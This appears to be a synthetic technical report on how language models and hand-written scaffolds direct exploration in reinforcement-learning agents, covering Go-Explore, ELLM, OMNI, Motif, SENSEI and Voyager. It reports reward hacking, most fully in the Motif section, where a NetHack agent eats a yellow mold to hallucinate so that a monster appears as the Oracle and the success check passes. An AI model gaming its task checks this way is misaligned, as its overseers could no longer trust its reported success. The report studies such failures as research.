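# How language models direct exploration in agents, and what their scaffolds contribute

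## Exploration by hand-written rules: Go-Explore, 2019–2021

An agent explores when it tries actions or visits places without yet knowing the outcome, and exploits when it repeats what has already worked. It needs both, but exploration becomes the bottleneck when success is rare, because an agent that has never reached the exit of a maze has no successful route to repeat.

For a long time people either wrote the rules that guided exploration or trained a network to reward the agent for surprises. Since 2023 many agents have used a large language model for this. The model reads a description of the situation and picks a promising state, the next task to try or a discovery to keep. These agents also contain a good deal of ordinary code, so when one succeeds it is often unclear how much the model contributed and how much the code did. Separating the two contributions would help show where optimization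 happens in an agent. Go-Explore, a family of algorithms from a team at Uber AI, is a useful baseline because it contains no language model and set records on two Atari games long used to test exploration. The first preprint appeared in 2019, and *Nature* published the mature version in 2021.

### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a program that receives observations from an environment and sends back actions. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the agent moves an explorer. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and part of it might be "jump when a skull rolls close". This work belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which the environment also returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to collect more of it. The policy is usually a neural network, whose weights are learned numbers that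 determine, for instance, how much a patch of white pixels near the explorer raises the probability of a jump.

A scaffold, or harness, is the program around a model. In a text adventure, a scaffold might paste the last ten room descriptions into the model's input, extract the command "go east" from the reply and pass it to the game. The distinction between model and scaffold matters most for agents built on a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data such as web text. The model's weights normally stay fixed while the agent runs, so anything the agent finds out must be stored in the scaffold or in the text the scaffold feeds back to the model.

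Rewards can be sparse. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), the main paper on Go-Explore, gives the example of a household robot that earns a reward only when it reaches the coffee machine. The robot may need to make a long run of correct moves before it receives any signal. A designer could reward it for reducing its straight-line distance to the machine, but such a reward can be deceptive, since following it may lead the robot into a dead end. It can also lead to reward hacking, in which the robot collects the reward in a way nobody wanted, such as by knocking over furniture.

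Researchers call a problem hard exploration when rewards are so rare or misleading that random actions almost never find them. The standard example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In *TopoExplore*, Carlson (2026) traces its reputation to 2015, when DQN, a network that had learned many other Atari games, scored zero on it. The first level has 24 rooms, several behind doors that need keys.

### Random and directed exploration

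The simplest way to explore is at random. In ε-greedy, a common scheme, the agent follows its current policy but takes a random action a small fraction ε of the time. Directed exploration relies on an estimate of where something new or useful lies. One widely used form, intrinsic motivation, adds an artificial reward for states the agent has rarely seen, often 1/√n for a state visited n times, so that the agent learns to seek them out.

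Directing exploration involves a goal, judgment and memory. Someone who has lost a wallet has a goal (the wallet), uses judgment about likely places (a coat pocket before the fridge) and needs memory of where they have already looked. An agent's goal is what it seeks, its judgment is its estimate of which option looks promising, and its memory is what it keeps from earlier attempts. The papers on Go-Explore do not use this split, but this report uses it to compare systems because different parts of an agent can supply each ingredient. For example, a person may set the goal while a network judges the options and a plain database holds the memory.

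### Detachment and derailment

Ecoffet and colleagues attributed the poor exploration of earlier algorithms, including those with exploration bonuses, to two problems they called detachment and derailment.

Detachment is "losing track of interesting areas to explore from". Suppose an agent with a novelty bonus stands between two long corridors. It goes part of the way down the left one, using up the bonus there, then happens to enter the right one and trains there for a long time. As the network's weights change, the policy loses the ability to reach the point where it stopped in the left corridor. The path back is already familiar and gives no bonus, so the agent has no incentive to return, although unexplored rooms may lie just beyond that point. Letting the bonus grow back with time does not help much, because the same sequence can repeat indefinitely.

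Derailment occurs when an agent's exploratory actions keep it from returning to a state it has reached before. If a ledge is 100 precise actions from the start, and any random action on the way makes the agent miss it, then with ε at 5% the agent reaches the ledge with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Cutting ε to 1% raises this to 37%, but the agent then barely explores from the ledge, taking only about one random action in its next 100 moves. Starting with a high ε and gradually lowering it doesn't solve the problem, because by the time the agent can reach the ledge reliably, it has almost stopped exploring.

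Ecoffet and colleagues doubt that a trained policy would remove the dilemma by acting decisively in familiar places and hesitantly in new ones, because neural networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike their training data. They instead separated the two activities completely, so that the agent first goes back without exploring and only then explores.

### The Go-Explore loop

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has reached, each stored with the sequence of actions that led there. The archive starts with only the initial state and grows as the algorithm repeats a short cycle.

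Before the cycle can run, something has to determine when two states count as the same. A game produces far too many distinct frames to store, so Go-Explore groups similar ones into cells. In the version without game-specific knowledge, the program turns each frame grey, shrinks it and reduces the number of brightness levels, so that frames that look alike collapse into one cell. The right amount of shrinking differs from game to game. If every frame forms its own cell the archive becomes unmanageable, and if all frames share one cell nothing ever counts as new. The program therefore tests different settings at intervals on a sample of recent frames and keeps the setting with the highest value of

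O = H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

Here n is the number of cells that a setting produces, T is the target number of cells, and H measures how evenly the frames are spread over the cells, with 1 for a perfectly even spread. A setting with a perfectly even spread scores 1 if it produces T cells and 1/√2, about 0.71, if it produces 2T.

The version with domain knowledge defines cells by the features a player would consider relevant. In Montezuma's Revenge, these are the level, the room, the explorer's position on a coarse grid, and the keys the explorer holds and where it found them. Small hand-written classifiers extract these features from the screen.

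The cycle opens with the selection of a cell to return to. In the standard version each cell has the weight

W = 1 / √(C + 1)

where C is the number of exploration bursts that have passed through the cell, and the program draws a cell with probability proportional to its weight. Take an archive of three cells:

| Cell | Count C | Weight W | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance hall | 99 | 0.10 | 12.5% |
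| Ladder | 24 | 0.20 | 25% |
| Far ledge | 3 | 0.50 | 62.5% |

The weights sum to 0.80, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The square root keeps the preference for less-visited cells fairly mild. The entrance hall has 33 times as many visits as the ledge but is still a fifth as likely to be chosen. If further bursts raise the ledge's count to 24 while the other counts stay the same, the chances become 40% each for the ledge and ladder and 20% for the hall. No cell's chance ever drops to zero. This protects against detachment, because a neglected frontier stays in the archive and can still be selected however long the program explores elsewhere. The 2019 version used a longer formula, which Carlson sets out. It combined three counts for each cell: how often the program had chosen it, how often the program had encountered it, and how often the program had chosen it since it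 last led to something new or better.

For Montezuma's Revenge with domain knowledge, Ecoffet and colleagues extended the weight to

W′ = 0.1^(L − l) × (W + (2 − h)/10 + k)

In this formula l is the cell's level in the game and L is the highest level in the archive. The number h, from 0 to 2, counts how many of the cells immediately to the left and right are already in the archive. The term k is 1 for the cell with the most keys at a given spot and 0 for any other cell there. For example, two cells may be at the same spot on the highest level, each with both neighbours in the archive, but the explorer holds a key in only one of them. If the cell with the key has been seen 24 times, its weight is 0.2 + 0 + 1 = 1.2. The keyless cell, seen only 3 times, has a weight of 0.5. The program therefore picks the cell with the key more than twice as often, despite having seen it eight times as much.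 Being one level further back cuts a cell's weight to a tenth. The weights reflect what players of the game already know, that keys open doors and later levels deserve more attention.

Next, the program returns to a saved state. Atari games run in an emulator, so the program can restore the state directly, without making any moves that could go wrong. It then explores from there for 100 actions, or until the game ends. At each step it repeats the previous action with 95% probability and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random, so it tends to keep going in one direction.

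Finally, the program updates the archive. It adds every state that falls into a new cell, along with its trajectory. If a burst reaches a known cell with a higher score or in fewer steps, the new state and trajectory replace the old ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) describes the whole phase as essentially a biased random tree search. Random bursts grow the tree, and the selection weight biases where they start.

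This exploration phase produces recorded action sequences that work in a deterministic game but fail as soon as the game responds a little differently. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a busy highway with a footbridge over it. If the program can save its progress between cars, it will eventually find a lucky sequence straight across the road. That route will replace the footbridge route because it is shorter, although no policy could follow it reliably.

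Go-Explore therefore has a second phase, robustification, which trains a neural network on the recordings. The network practises from points near the end of a recorded run, then from progressively earlier ones. During this training, the game uses "sticky actions", which means it sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of the one the agent just chose. The published scores come from the finished network.

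### Montezuma's Revenge with and without domain knowledge

Ecoffet and colleagues count experience in game frames, and the agent acts once every four frames.

| Montezuma's Revenge | Without domain knowledge | With domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration phase, per run | 2 billion frames (500 million actions) | 1 billion frames (250 million actions) |
| Robustification | 10 billion frames (2.5 billion actions) | 10 billion frames (2.5 billion actions) |
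| Mean score of the finished network | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |

The best earlier algorithm under the same test conditions averaged 11,618. An average human player scores 4,753, and the human world record is 1.2 million. The budgets are large, and the table somewhat understates them because robustification used recordings from ten exploration runs. In the version without domain knowledge, producing a finished network therefore took about 30 billion frames.

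With half the exploration, the version given information about rooms and keys scored about 40 times as much. But this ratio exaggerates the difference in exploring. The game has three distinct levels, and the levels after them are nearly identical, according to Uber's November 2018 announcement of the method, *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*. An agent that can finish the third level can keep collecting points until time runs out, so a score of 1.7 million mostly reflects getting through that level at all. Ecoffet and colleagues found that the time limit of 400,000 frames held back their best networks. With the limit removed, one of them frequently passed 40 million points.

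Pitfall, a game of 255 rooms on which earlier algorithms had scored no points under these conditions, gives a cleaner comparison. The mean score rose from 6,954 without domain knowledge to 102,571 with it, out of a possible 112,000 or so. Both versions chose among cells by visit counts alone, because none of the special selection weights the team tried for Pitfall improved substantially on the plain formula. Robustification ran 50% longer in the version with domain knowledge, which may account for a little of the gain. The rest must come from the definition of a cell, which determines what the program counts as a new place. On this game, that definition mattered far more than any refinement in how the program chose among cells. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, taking neighbouring cells into account during selection improved the results a great deal.

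Go-Explore did not need game-specific advice to work. The version that only shrinks frames beat the average human on all eleven of the hard or unsolved Atari games the team focused on, and in each it matched or beat the best earlier algorithm. Its rules were written once and applied to every game, but they still rely on a human assumption that a frame that looks different at low resolution is probably worth keeping. Gallouédec and Dellandréa point out in *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* that when an assumption of this kind is wrong and the division into cells is uninformative, Go-Explore can fail to explore at all.

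### Where the direction came from

In the version that produced these scores, the scaffold directed all of the exploration, and no neural network took part. Training began only after the exploration phase had produced its recordings. The update rule encoded the goal of reaching new cells by good routes. People supplied the judgment by writing the definition of a cell and the selection weight. The downscaling settings were adjusted automatically, but towards an objective that people had also written. The archive served as memory, and the actions were random.

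How much each ingredient contributed is harder to establish, but a robotics experiment gives some evidence about memory. Ecoffet and colleagues simulated a robot arm that was rewarded only for putting an object on the correct one of four shelves, two of which were behind latched doors. As a control, they trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with a novelty bonus. The control used the same cells as Go-Explore, and its bonus of 1/√n was almost the same formula as the selection weight, so the two methods had nearly identical goals and judgment. However, the control had no archive and could not jump back to a saved state.

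The control never found a reward in 2 billion frames, while Go-Explore's exploration phase needed 20 million to find ways of filling every shelf. The control's visit counts suggest that it failed because the arm could discover a grasp but could not reliably return to one, much as the account of derailment predicts. In all 20 of the runs the researchers examined, the arm at some point had both fingers on the object. In 18 of them, however, it reached that position at least ten times less often than it touched the object with one finger, although the rarer position carried the larger bonus. The control lacked both the archive and the saved states and also had to learn its movements, so the comparison is not a clean ablation, an experiment that removes a single component and measures the loss.

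The same paper also tested policy-based Go-Explore, in which a network learns to travel to a chosen cell instead of the program restoring a saved state. After arriving, the agent either acts at random or lets the network steer it towards further cells, with equal probability. The two ways of exploring did equally well at the start of training, but by the end the network had discovered roughly four times as many new cells as random actions had in both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. Mean scores reached 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, above earlier algorithms and average human play but well below the version with saved states and domain knowledge.

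The network had learned how to reach cells, but fixed, hand-written rules still determined which cells to try. In 10% of cases the next target was a neighbouring cell missing from the archive, in 22.5% it was any neighbouring cell, and otherwise the program drew a cell from the archive using the usual weights.

Such rules require someone to know in advance what will matter. A programmer who has played Montezuma's Revenge can write a bonus for keys, but few could do the same for a game they had never seen. A pretrained model might supply that knowledge, and *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) later used one for selection, action and archiving. Hand-written selection could still be improved, however. In July 2026, Carlson added one term to Go-Explore's score, a bonus for cells on the edge of an unvisited region enclosed by visited cells. The new version, TopoExplore, found the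 goal in 167 of 189 two-dimensional test worlds, compared with 152 for plain Go-Explore, but scored no better on Montezuma's Revenge.

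## Language models as a source of curiosity rewards and practice tasks, 2023–2026

The text used to train language models contains a lot of information about what keys, doors and staircases are for. From 2023, several groups used this knowledge to train agents without having the language models act. Instead, they trained a separate, much smaller policy by reinforcement learning, while the language model suggested goals, selected practice tasks or compared situations the policy might reach.

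### ELLM: rewards for sensible goals

In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) tested ELLM, a method that rewards an agent for reaching goals that a language model has suggested. They tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which many achievements depend on earlier ones. They added useless actions such as "eat zombie", which gave the agent many nonsensical things to try.

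At each step a captioner, a program that puts the game state into words, describes the agent's situation. The scaffold adds a list of available verbs and sends the prompt to OpenAI's Codex model, which returns suggestions such as "chop tree". Once the agent has acted, another captioner describes what changed. A small language model called SentenceBERT converts that caption c and each suggested goal g into vectors, and the scaffold computes the cosine of the angle between them:

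Δ(c, g) = E(c)·E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

The agent's reward is the highest similarity, Δ, between the caption and any goal if that value exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.9, for instance, a caption that matches a goal word for word earns 1, while one with a similarity of 0.7 earns 0. Codex supplies the goals and determines which ones make sense. The scaffold's memory is only a list of the goals reached in the current episode, which it deletes from the available goals so the agent can't keep collecting the same reward.

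ELLM's agent unlocked about 6 achievements per episode during training, compared with 9 for an oracle whose hand-coded rules rewarded only sensible goals. Methods that reward novelty alone stayed below 3. One of them used the same kind of hand-coded rewards as the oracle and also rewarded each goal only once per episode, but it rewarded every goal the game could express, including "drink tree". The gap between this method and the oracle shows how much it helps to know which goals make sense, and ELLM closed about half of it using Codex.

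Codex managed this even though only 65% of its suggestions were both sensible and achievable. Suggestions that didn't fit the situation did little harm, because the agent could rarely carry them out. But 32% of the goals the agent was rewarded for defied common sense. Omissions could be worse. Codex's suggestions never included making a wooden pickaxe, and Du and colleagues warn that such a gap can permanently keep the agent from learning a key skill.

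A second test used a simulated house with misplaced objects. A language model answered yes or no to whether each object belonged in each place. It recognised 86% and 88% of the correct placements in two rooms but only 50% and 67% in the other two. The agent did much better during pretraining in the first two rooms, so its success may depend on the quality of the advice, but four rooms are a small sample and they differed in other ways.

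### OMNI: choosing what to practise

A language model can also select an agent's training tasks. It then forms part of an automatic curriculum, which chooses the agent's next task based on what the agent can already do. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) combined a model with an older method based on learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate. Three of the paper's four authors had worked on Go-Explore.

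OMNI's program keeps a fast-moving and a slower-moving average of the success rate on each task. The difference between them measures learning progress, and the program favours tasks where it is largest. A reweighting step magnifies changes at low success rates. Tasks that the agent always fails or always completes show no change, so they get little practice. But learning progress doesn't measure whether a task is worth learning. An agent that can collect two pieces of wood can still make progress on collecting three, then four, and so on.

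OMNI therefore prompts a foundation model to label tasks as interesting or boring, given what the agent already does well, and multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. Suppose learning progress gives "collect seven wood" a weight of 0.6 and "make stone pickaxe" a weight of 0.2. Without the model's labels, the agent practises collecting wood 75% of the time. If the model labels only that task boring, its weight falls to 0.0006 and the agent practises it 0.3% of the time.

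For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 15 Crafter tasks they considered interesting, 90 boring ones that repeated those tasks with larger numbers, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They also ran tests in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20%, or 60% in AI2-THOR.

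| Tasks learned | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | Learning progress and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, sampling tasks by learning progress instead of uniformly raised the total by 51 tasks, and adding the language model raised it by another 27. Learning progress, a statistic that doesn't require a language model, therefore produced about two-thirds of the overall gain, but only slightly more than half of the gain on interesting tasks.

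The model's labels were nearly as useful as those of an oracle that had the right answers. But the labeling was relatively easy, because the researchers had generated most of the boring tasks by changing a number, and the prompt included examples of how to choose. OMNI also beat learning progress when the boring tasks were a little harder to spot because they were combinations or synonyms of interesting ones.

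In the AI2-THOR experiment, GPT-4 generated the tasks and wrote the conditions for checking whether the agent had completed them, while the two comparison methods drew on randomly generated tasks that were mostly too difficult. The result therefore reflects GPT-4's judgment about difficulty as well as interest. A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also has a model write the environment code. It then prompts a model to compare each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and decide whether it is interestingly new.

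### Motif: from preferences to a reward

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to build a reward function before the agent began to train. The agent played NetHack, a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monster and a new map every time. On 10–20% of screens, the game prints a short message, such as "The door opens.", which *Motif* treated as a caption.

The researchers first collected about 10 million observations from agents learning to maximise the game score, and drew 500,000 pairs from them. For each pair, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, compared the two messages and answered 1, 2 or none to indicate which showed better progress. The standard prompt mentioned killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs as ways to score.

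Next, they trained a small network to assign each message a number r, so that preferred messages would get higher numbers. The training uses the Bradley–Terry model, which converts two scores into the probability that the first message is the better one:

P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

The loss is −ln P if Llama's answer was 1 and −ln(1 − P) if it was 2. For "none", the loss is the average of these two values.

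One actual pair was "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." and "It's solid stone." Llama chose the first. If the network initially scores both messages 0, then P = 0.5 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The slope of the loss is P − 1 = −0.5 for the first score and +0.5 for the second, so a training step raises the first score and lowers the second. If the scores reach 1.5 and −0.5, P rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If those scores were reversed, the loss would be 2.13. If Llama had answered "none", the loss would have been lowest with equal scores. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, and half a million comparisons are enough to arrange the messages on a common scale.

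Before using the scores as rewards, the scaffold standardises them and sets the lower half to zero. It divides the rest by N³, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. A reward of 1.5 for a message's first appearance falls to 0.19 for the second and 0.06 for the third. The agent then trains with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on this reward alone or on a weighted sum of it and the game's own reward.

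The agent trained only on Llama's preferences achieved a higher game score than an agent trained directly on the score. Using both rewards raised the score further. Other tasks gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth dungeon level. Motif made significant progress on these, while agents trained on the game's reward, with or without a standard novelty bonus, never succeeded. On the easier task of reaching the second level, Motif learned faster than the agent with the novelty bonus but finished with a lower success rate.

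Two ablations show that both the model and the hand-written code were necessary. When Klissarov and colleagues gave every message a value of 1, which removed Llama's contribution, the results were not competitive. When they removed the division by counts, the agent looped endlessly, pursuing armour and weapons it had no action to use. Llama's preference for useful equipment was reasonable, but the messages didn't indicate that this agent couldn't use it. They also tested a language model that chose actions directly, which made no progress.

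### An agent that hallucinated its goal

The hardest NetHack task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Earlier methods had made no meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. Motif's combined reward produced a success rate of about 30%, but when Klissarov and colleagues inspected the agent's behaviour, they found that it almost never left the first level.

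The agent had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, then to kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. While the agent is hallucinating, the game displays monsters as other characters. The agent then stayed close to a monster without attacking it, and if the monster happened to appear as the Oracle, the program that checked for success counted the task as complete.

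Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition. Agents trained only on the game's reward did not discover the trick. Llama's preferences encouraged the agent to survive and fight, and those skills let it reach a loophole in the task reward. With a reworded prompt of almost the same meaning, the agent instead learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. When the task required the agent to be sober, the agent trained with the original prompt still succeeded, but less often. The 30% figure is therefore a poor measure of exploration, although agents trained with Motif could explore far enough when the task required it.

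### From captions to images

Captions limit what these methods can reward. Motif's reward network takes only the message as input, although the screen also shows the map and the character's health. It gives no reward for finding a promising corridor if the game prints no message about it. Llama's answers were also somewhat biased towards longer messages, which may have made the reward less accurate.

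ELLM needs a caption for every state and every change, but most environments print no messages. In most experiments, Du and colleagues generated the captions from the simulator's internal data. They also trained a captioner on about 1,750 labelled examples. It rarely missed an achievement but often reported ones that hadn't happened, and the agent performed worse with these captions, though still relatively well. Du and colleagues expect ELLM to be less useful for tasks such as fine manipulation, where words don't capture what matters.

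*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) used images instead of captions. GPT-4 compared pairs of images, and a network learned a reward from GPT-4's answers, as in Motif. *SENSEI* used 100,000 pairs for each of two tasks in MiniHack, a set of small NetHack-style dungeons, and 200,000 for Robodesk, in which a simulated arm can move objects on a desk. At the prices given in the paper, labelling the Robodesk pairs from two camera angles would have cost about $1,200.

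SENSEI's agent also learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action, and this model learns to predict the interestingness reward too. The agent can then estimate how interesting a situation would be before reaching it. A group of eight further networks predicts the next state, and their disagreement serves as a measure of how unfamiliar the outcome is. The exploration reward adds the two signals:

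reward = a × interestingness + b × disagreement

In the MiniHack task with a key and a locked room, a is 1 and b is 0.1 in ordinary states. Once predicted interestingness reaches the top 10%, a falls to 0.3 and b rises to 1. The agent therefore heads for something interesting, such as a key, and then tries unfamiliar actions there. Sancaktar and colleagues took the idea from Go-Explore, but SENSEI has no archive of states and cannot jump back to earlier ones.

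In both MiniHack tasks, SENSEI collected more rewards during exploration than Plan2Explore, a strong method that uses disagreement alone. When disagreement was removed from SENSEI, the agent carried the key to a chest and stayed beside it, because being there with the key already counted as interesting and opening the chest would have ended the episode.

The world model also made later learning faster. In the locked-room task, PPO took over 20 million steps to succeed consistently, and Sancaktar and colleagues estimate that SENSEI needed 10 to 100 times fewer. The lower end seems fairer, since SENSEI had already used half a million steps to collect images and another half million to explore.

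On the robot desk, SENSEI interacted more with most objects than Plan2Explore, which mainly stretched its arm, though the comparison used only three runs. People also supplied some of the judgment about what was interesting. The prompt listed signs of interest, such as holding an object, but the list wasn't essential, since a version in which GPT-4 wrote its own description of the scene did about as well. The researchers had also used a hand-written test of interestingness to preselect the image pairs. When this test replaced GPT-4 as the labeller, the agent interacted with objects even more often.

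Images also omit information. GPT-4 gave the same answer from both camera angles for only 69.7% of the Robodesk pairs, partly because the arm or another object could block the view. The researchers discarded the remaining pairs.

### Exploring by changing the instruction

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, so changing the instruction is another way to make them explore. Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prompt Driven Exploration*, leaving the reward unchanged. In one simulated task, a robot told to "close the microwave" picked up a nearby mug. When told to "push on the microwave door until it shuts", it sometimes succeeded, with no change to the model's weights. Small random changes to its movements would probably not have produced such a different plan.

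A vision-language model finds these instructions by watching videos of the robot's attempts. It summarises what went wrong and proposes five new prompts per task, and the robot tries each one ten times. The scaffold stores the summaries and success rates for the next round, and keeps any prompt that has worked at least once. After ten rounds, the pool of prompts is fixed and PPO starts training the robot policy.

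The final test uses only the original instruction, so what the robot learns from alternative instructions has to carry over to it. The scaffold therefore chooses the original more often as the robot gets better at following it. If the robot's running success rate with the original is 10%, it practises with that instruction in 20% of attempts, and at 50% or above it practises only with the original. In the main experiments, each update also adjusts the policy under both the original instruction and the one used in the attempt. Updating under both gave 59.6% success in training, compared with 49.6% when updates used only the original and 45.0% when they used only the alternative.

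The main baseline was PPO with ordinary random variation in the robot's actions. On two simulated tasks that Jiang and colleagues chose as illustrations, it was still at zero after 120 training steps, while their method reached 77.7% and 81.8%. A novelty bonus and a model that rewarded partial progress also stayed at zero on both tasks. On three tasks with a physical robot arm, the average success rate over 60 trials per method was 15% before reinforcement learning, 20% after PPO and 45% after PPO with varied prompts.

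For a suite of ten simulated tasks, the search for prompts used 10 calls to the vision-language model and 60,000 extra steps, compared with a budget of 15 million steps for training. The method reached the baseline's final performance 1.7 to 2.5 times as fast as the baseline did.

Random paraphrases did no better than ordinary PPO, so variety of wording does not explain the gain. But this control removed both the model's analysis of failures and the scaffold's rule of keeping only prompts that had worked, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The approach is also limited because a new instruction can only bring out movements the policy can already make. When the approach was applied to a language model on a set of programming problems, it led early, but the standard method finished ahead.

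### Where the judgment goes after training

Motif trains a small reward network on 500,000 comparisons made by Llama, whose weights contain enough information about NetHack to rank a staircase above solid stone. The network learns to approximate Llama's ranking, and PPO then trains a policy to earn high rewards from the network. The trained agent acts without Llama or the reward network.

Changing the prompt shows that the model's preferences affect the trained policy. Klissarov and colleagues started from a prompt with no hints about NetHack and added instructions to favour gold or combat, keeping the same pairs of messages. The resulting agents collected 106% more gold and killed 150% more monsters, respectively. A preference can also affect the policy without an explicit instruction. Agents trained on the game score killed their own pet in 99.4% of games because this earned points. Agents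 trained on Llama's preferences did so in 33.4%, though with wide variation between runs.

Much of the information in a language model's answers is lost when they are turned into a reward function and then a policy. Llama's answers placed "You kick the kitten" near the bottom of the ranking, but the reward function sets the whole lower half to zero, so the agent receives the same reward for kicking the kitten as for bumping into a wall. The policy learns which actions to take but cannot compare two messages. SENSEI retains more, because its world model can still estimate how interesting an imagined state would be.

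A trained policy can still direct exploration by itself. In Crafter, Du and colleagues trained new agents on seven specific tasks and replaced half of their random exploratory actions with actions from a frozen ELLM policy. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks, even in the version that received no goals from a language model. The frozen policy was a much smaller network than Codex, but it had learned enough common-sense behavior from Codex to guide another agent.

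An agent trained on rewards shaped by a language model learns habits that reflect the situations it met in training. If it meets an unfamiliar object later, it can't consult that model. Updating the reward during training helps only until training stops. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) took this approach in NetHack and matched the best earlier results on sparse-reward tasks without a large dataset collected in advance. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) instead trained the vision-language model that acts, rewarding it for reaching situations it predicted badly, so the curiosity reward and the policy share weights. Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, left the language model's weights unchanged and had the model choose tasks while the agent ran.

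## Voyager explores Minecraft with a skill library, 2023, and its successors

Minecraft is a game set in a landscape of blocks, with no set objective. Players gather materials and craft tools, and each tier of tools gives access to the next, in a hierarchy they call the tech tree. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent that explores this world with the help of GPT-4.

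GPT-4's weights stay fixed, so Voyager keeps what it learns in a skill library, a set of short JavaScript programs that have worked before and that the agent can retrieve and combine later.

### One cycle, from proposal to stored program

The cycle starts with the automatic curriculum. The scaffold sends GPT-4 a description of the agent's inventory, equipment and nearby blocks, along with lists of the tasks it has completed and failed. After five completed tasks, the scaffold adds nearby creatures to the description. After fifteen, it adds health and hunger, and GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, starts to write and answer questions about the situation, sometimes with the help of a Minecraft wiki. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has cobblestone and a crafting table, and GPT-4 might reply "Craft 1 stone shovel".

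The scaffold then searches the skill library for relevant programs. GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for the task, and an embedding model converts the suggestion and any feedback from the game into a vector. Each program in the library also has a vector, based on a description that GPT-3.5 wrote when the scaffold stored the program. The scaffold pastes the five programs with the closest vectors into GPT-4's next prompt, together with a set of basic commands.

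GPT-4 writes a function and the scaffold runs it. In the example, the first version tries to craft the shovel without any sticks, and the game interface returns a message that the agent needs two more sticks, and two more planks to make them. The scaffold adds this message to the prompt, and GPT-4 writes a new version that first checks for sticks and planks and mines a log if there are too few. When a program crashes, the scaffold also adds the error message to the prompt.

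After each run, a second GPT-4 call acts as a critic. Given the task and the agent's current state, it judges whether the agent has succeeded and suggests a correction if not. The agent has up to four rounds. If it succeeds, the scaffold moves the task to the completed list and stores the function, which later programs can call as a single step. If all four rounds fail, the scaffold adds the task to the failed list, which GPT-4 receives when it proposes the next task.

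### What people wrote into the scaffold

GPT-4 chose the tasks, but Wang and colleagues set the overall goal. They wrote in the prompt that the agent should "discover as many diverse things as possible" and become the best Minecraft player in the world. They also wrote eight rules, including that the next task should be "novel and interesting" but not too hard. The rules exclude building a shelter, even at night, because the agent is supposed to keep moving. They also exclude tasks that involve placing, building, planting or trading, because GPT-4 received only text and could not check the result.

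People also supplied the motor control. Mineflayer, an existing JavaScript interface for controlling Minecraft characters, handles walking and pathfinding. Wang and colleagues used it to write commands such as mineBlock, which mines a named block within 32 blocks of the agent, and killMob, which attacks a creature and collects what it drops. Other Minecraft agents have to learn these actions from screen images and low-level controls, so the team did not compare Voyager with them.

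The interface also gives Voyager information that a player can't read off the screen, such as the names of all the surrounding blocks. In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) tested Voyager without this information. It found a river in none of three attempts, compared with two of three when it had the information.

### Results from three runs

Within 160 prompting iterations, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents Wang and colleagues compared it with, and travelled 2.3 times as far. Those agents were ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions; Reflexion, which adds written reflection on mistakes; and AutoGPT, which splits a goal into subgoals. All three were designed for text tasks, so the team had to adapt them to Minecraft.

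The table gives the average number of iterations each agent needed to reach each tier of tools, with the spread between runs and the number of successful runs out of three.

| | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | never (0/3) | never (0/3) | never (0/3) | never (0/3) |
| Reflexion | never (0/3) | never (0/3) | never (0/3) | never (0/3) |
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 (3/3) | 94 ± 72 (3/3) | 135 ± 103 (3/3) | never (0/3) |
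| Voyager without its library | 7 ± 2 (3/3) | 9 ± 4 (3/3) | 29 ± 11 (3/3) | never (0/3) |
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 (3/3) | 11 ± 2 (3/3) | 21 ± 7 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |

The paper's abstract reports that Voyager reached milestones up to 15.3 times faster than earlier methods. This figure comes from making a wooden tool, which took AutoGPT 92 iterations and Voyager 6. With three runs and a spread of 72 iterations, the exact ratio means little, but the gap is still large. The version of AutoGPT tested also used GPT-4 for planning, so the same model could be fast or slow at this task depending on the program around it.

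The skill library accounts for little of that gap. Without it, Voyager reached wooden and stone tools about as quickly and iron tools somewhat later, though the spreads for iron overlap. The library's only clear advantage in the table is the diamond tool, which came from a single run.

### What each component contributed

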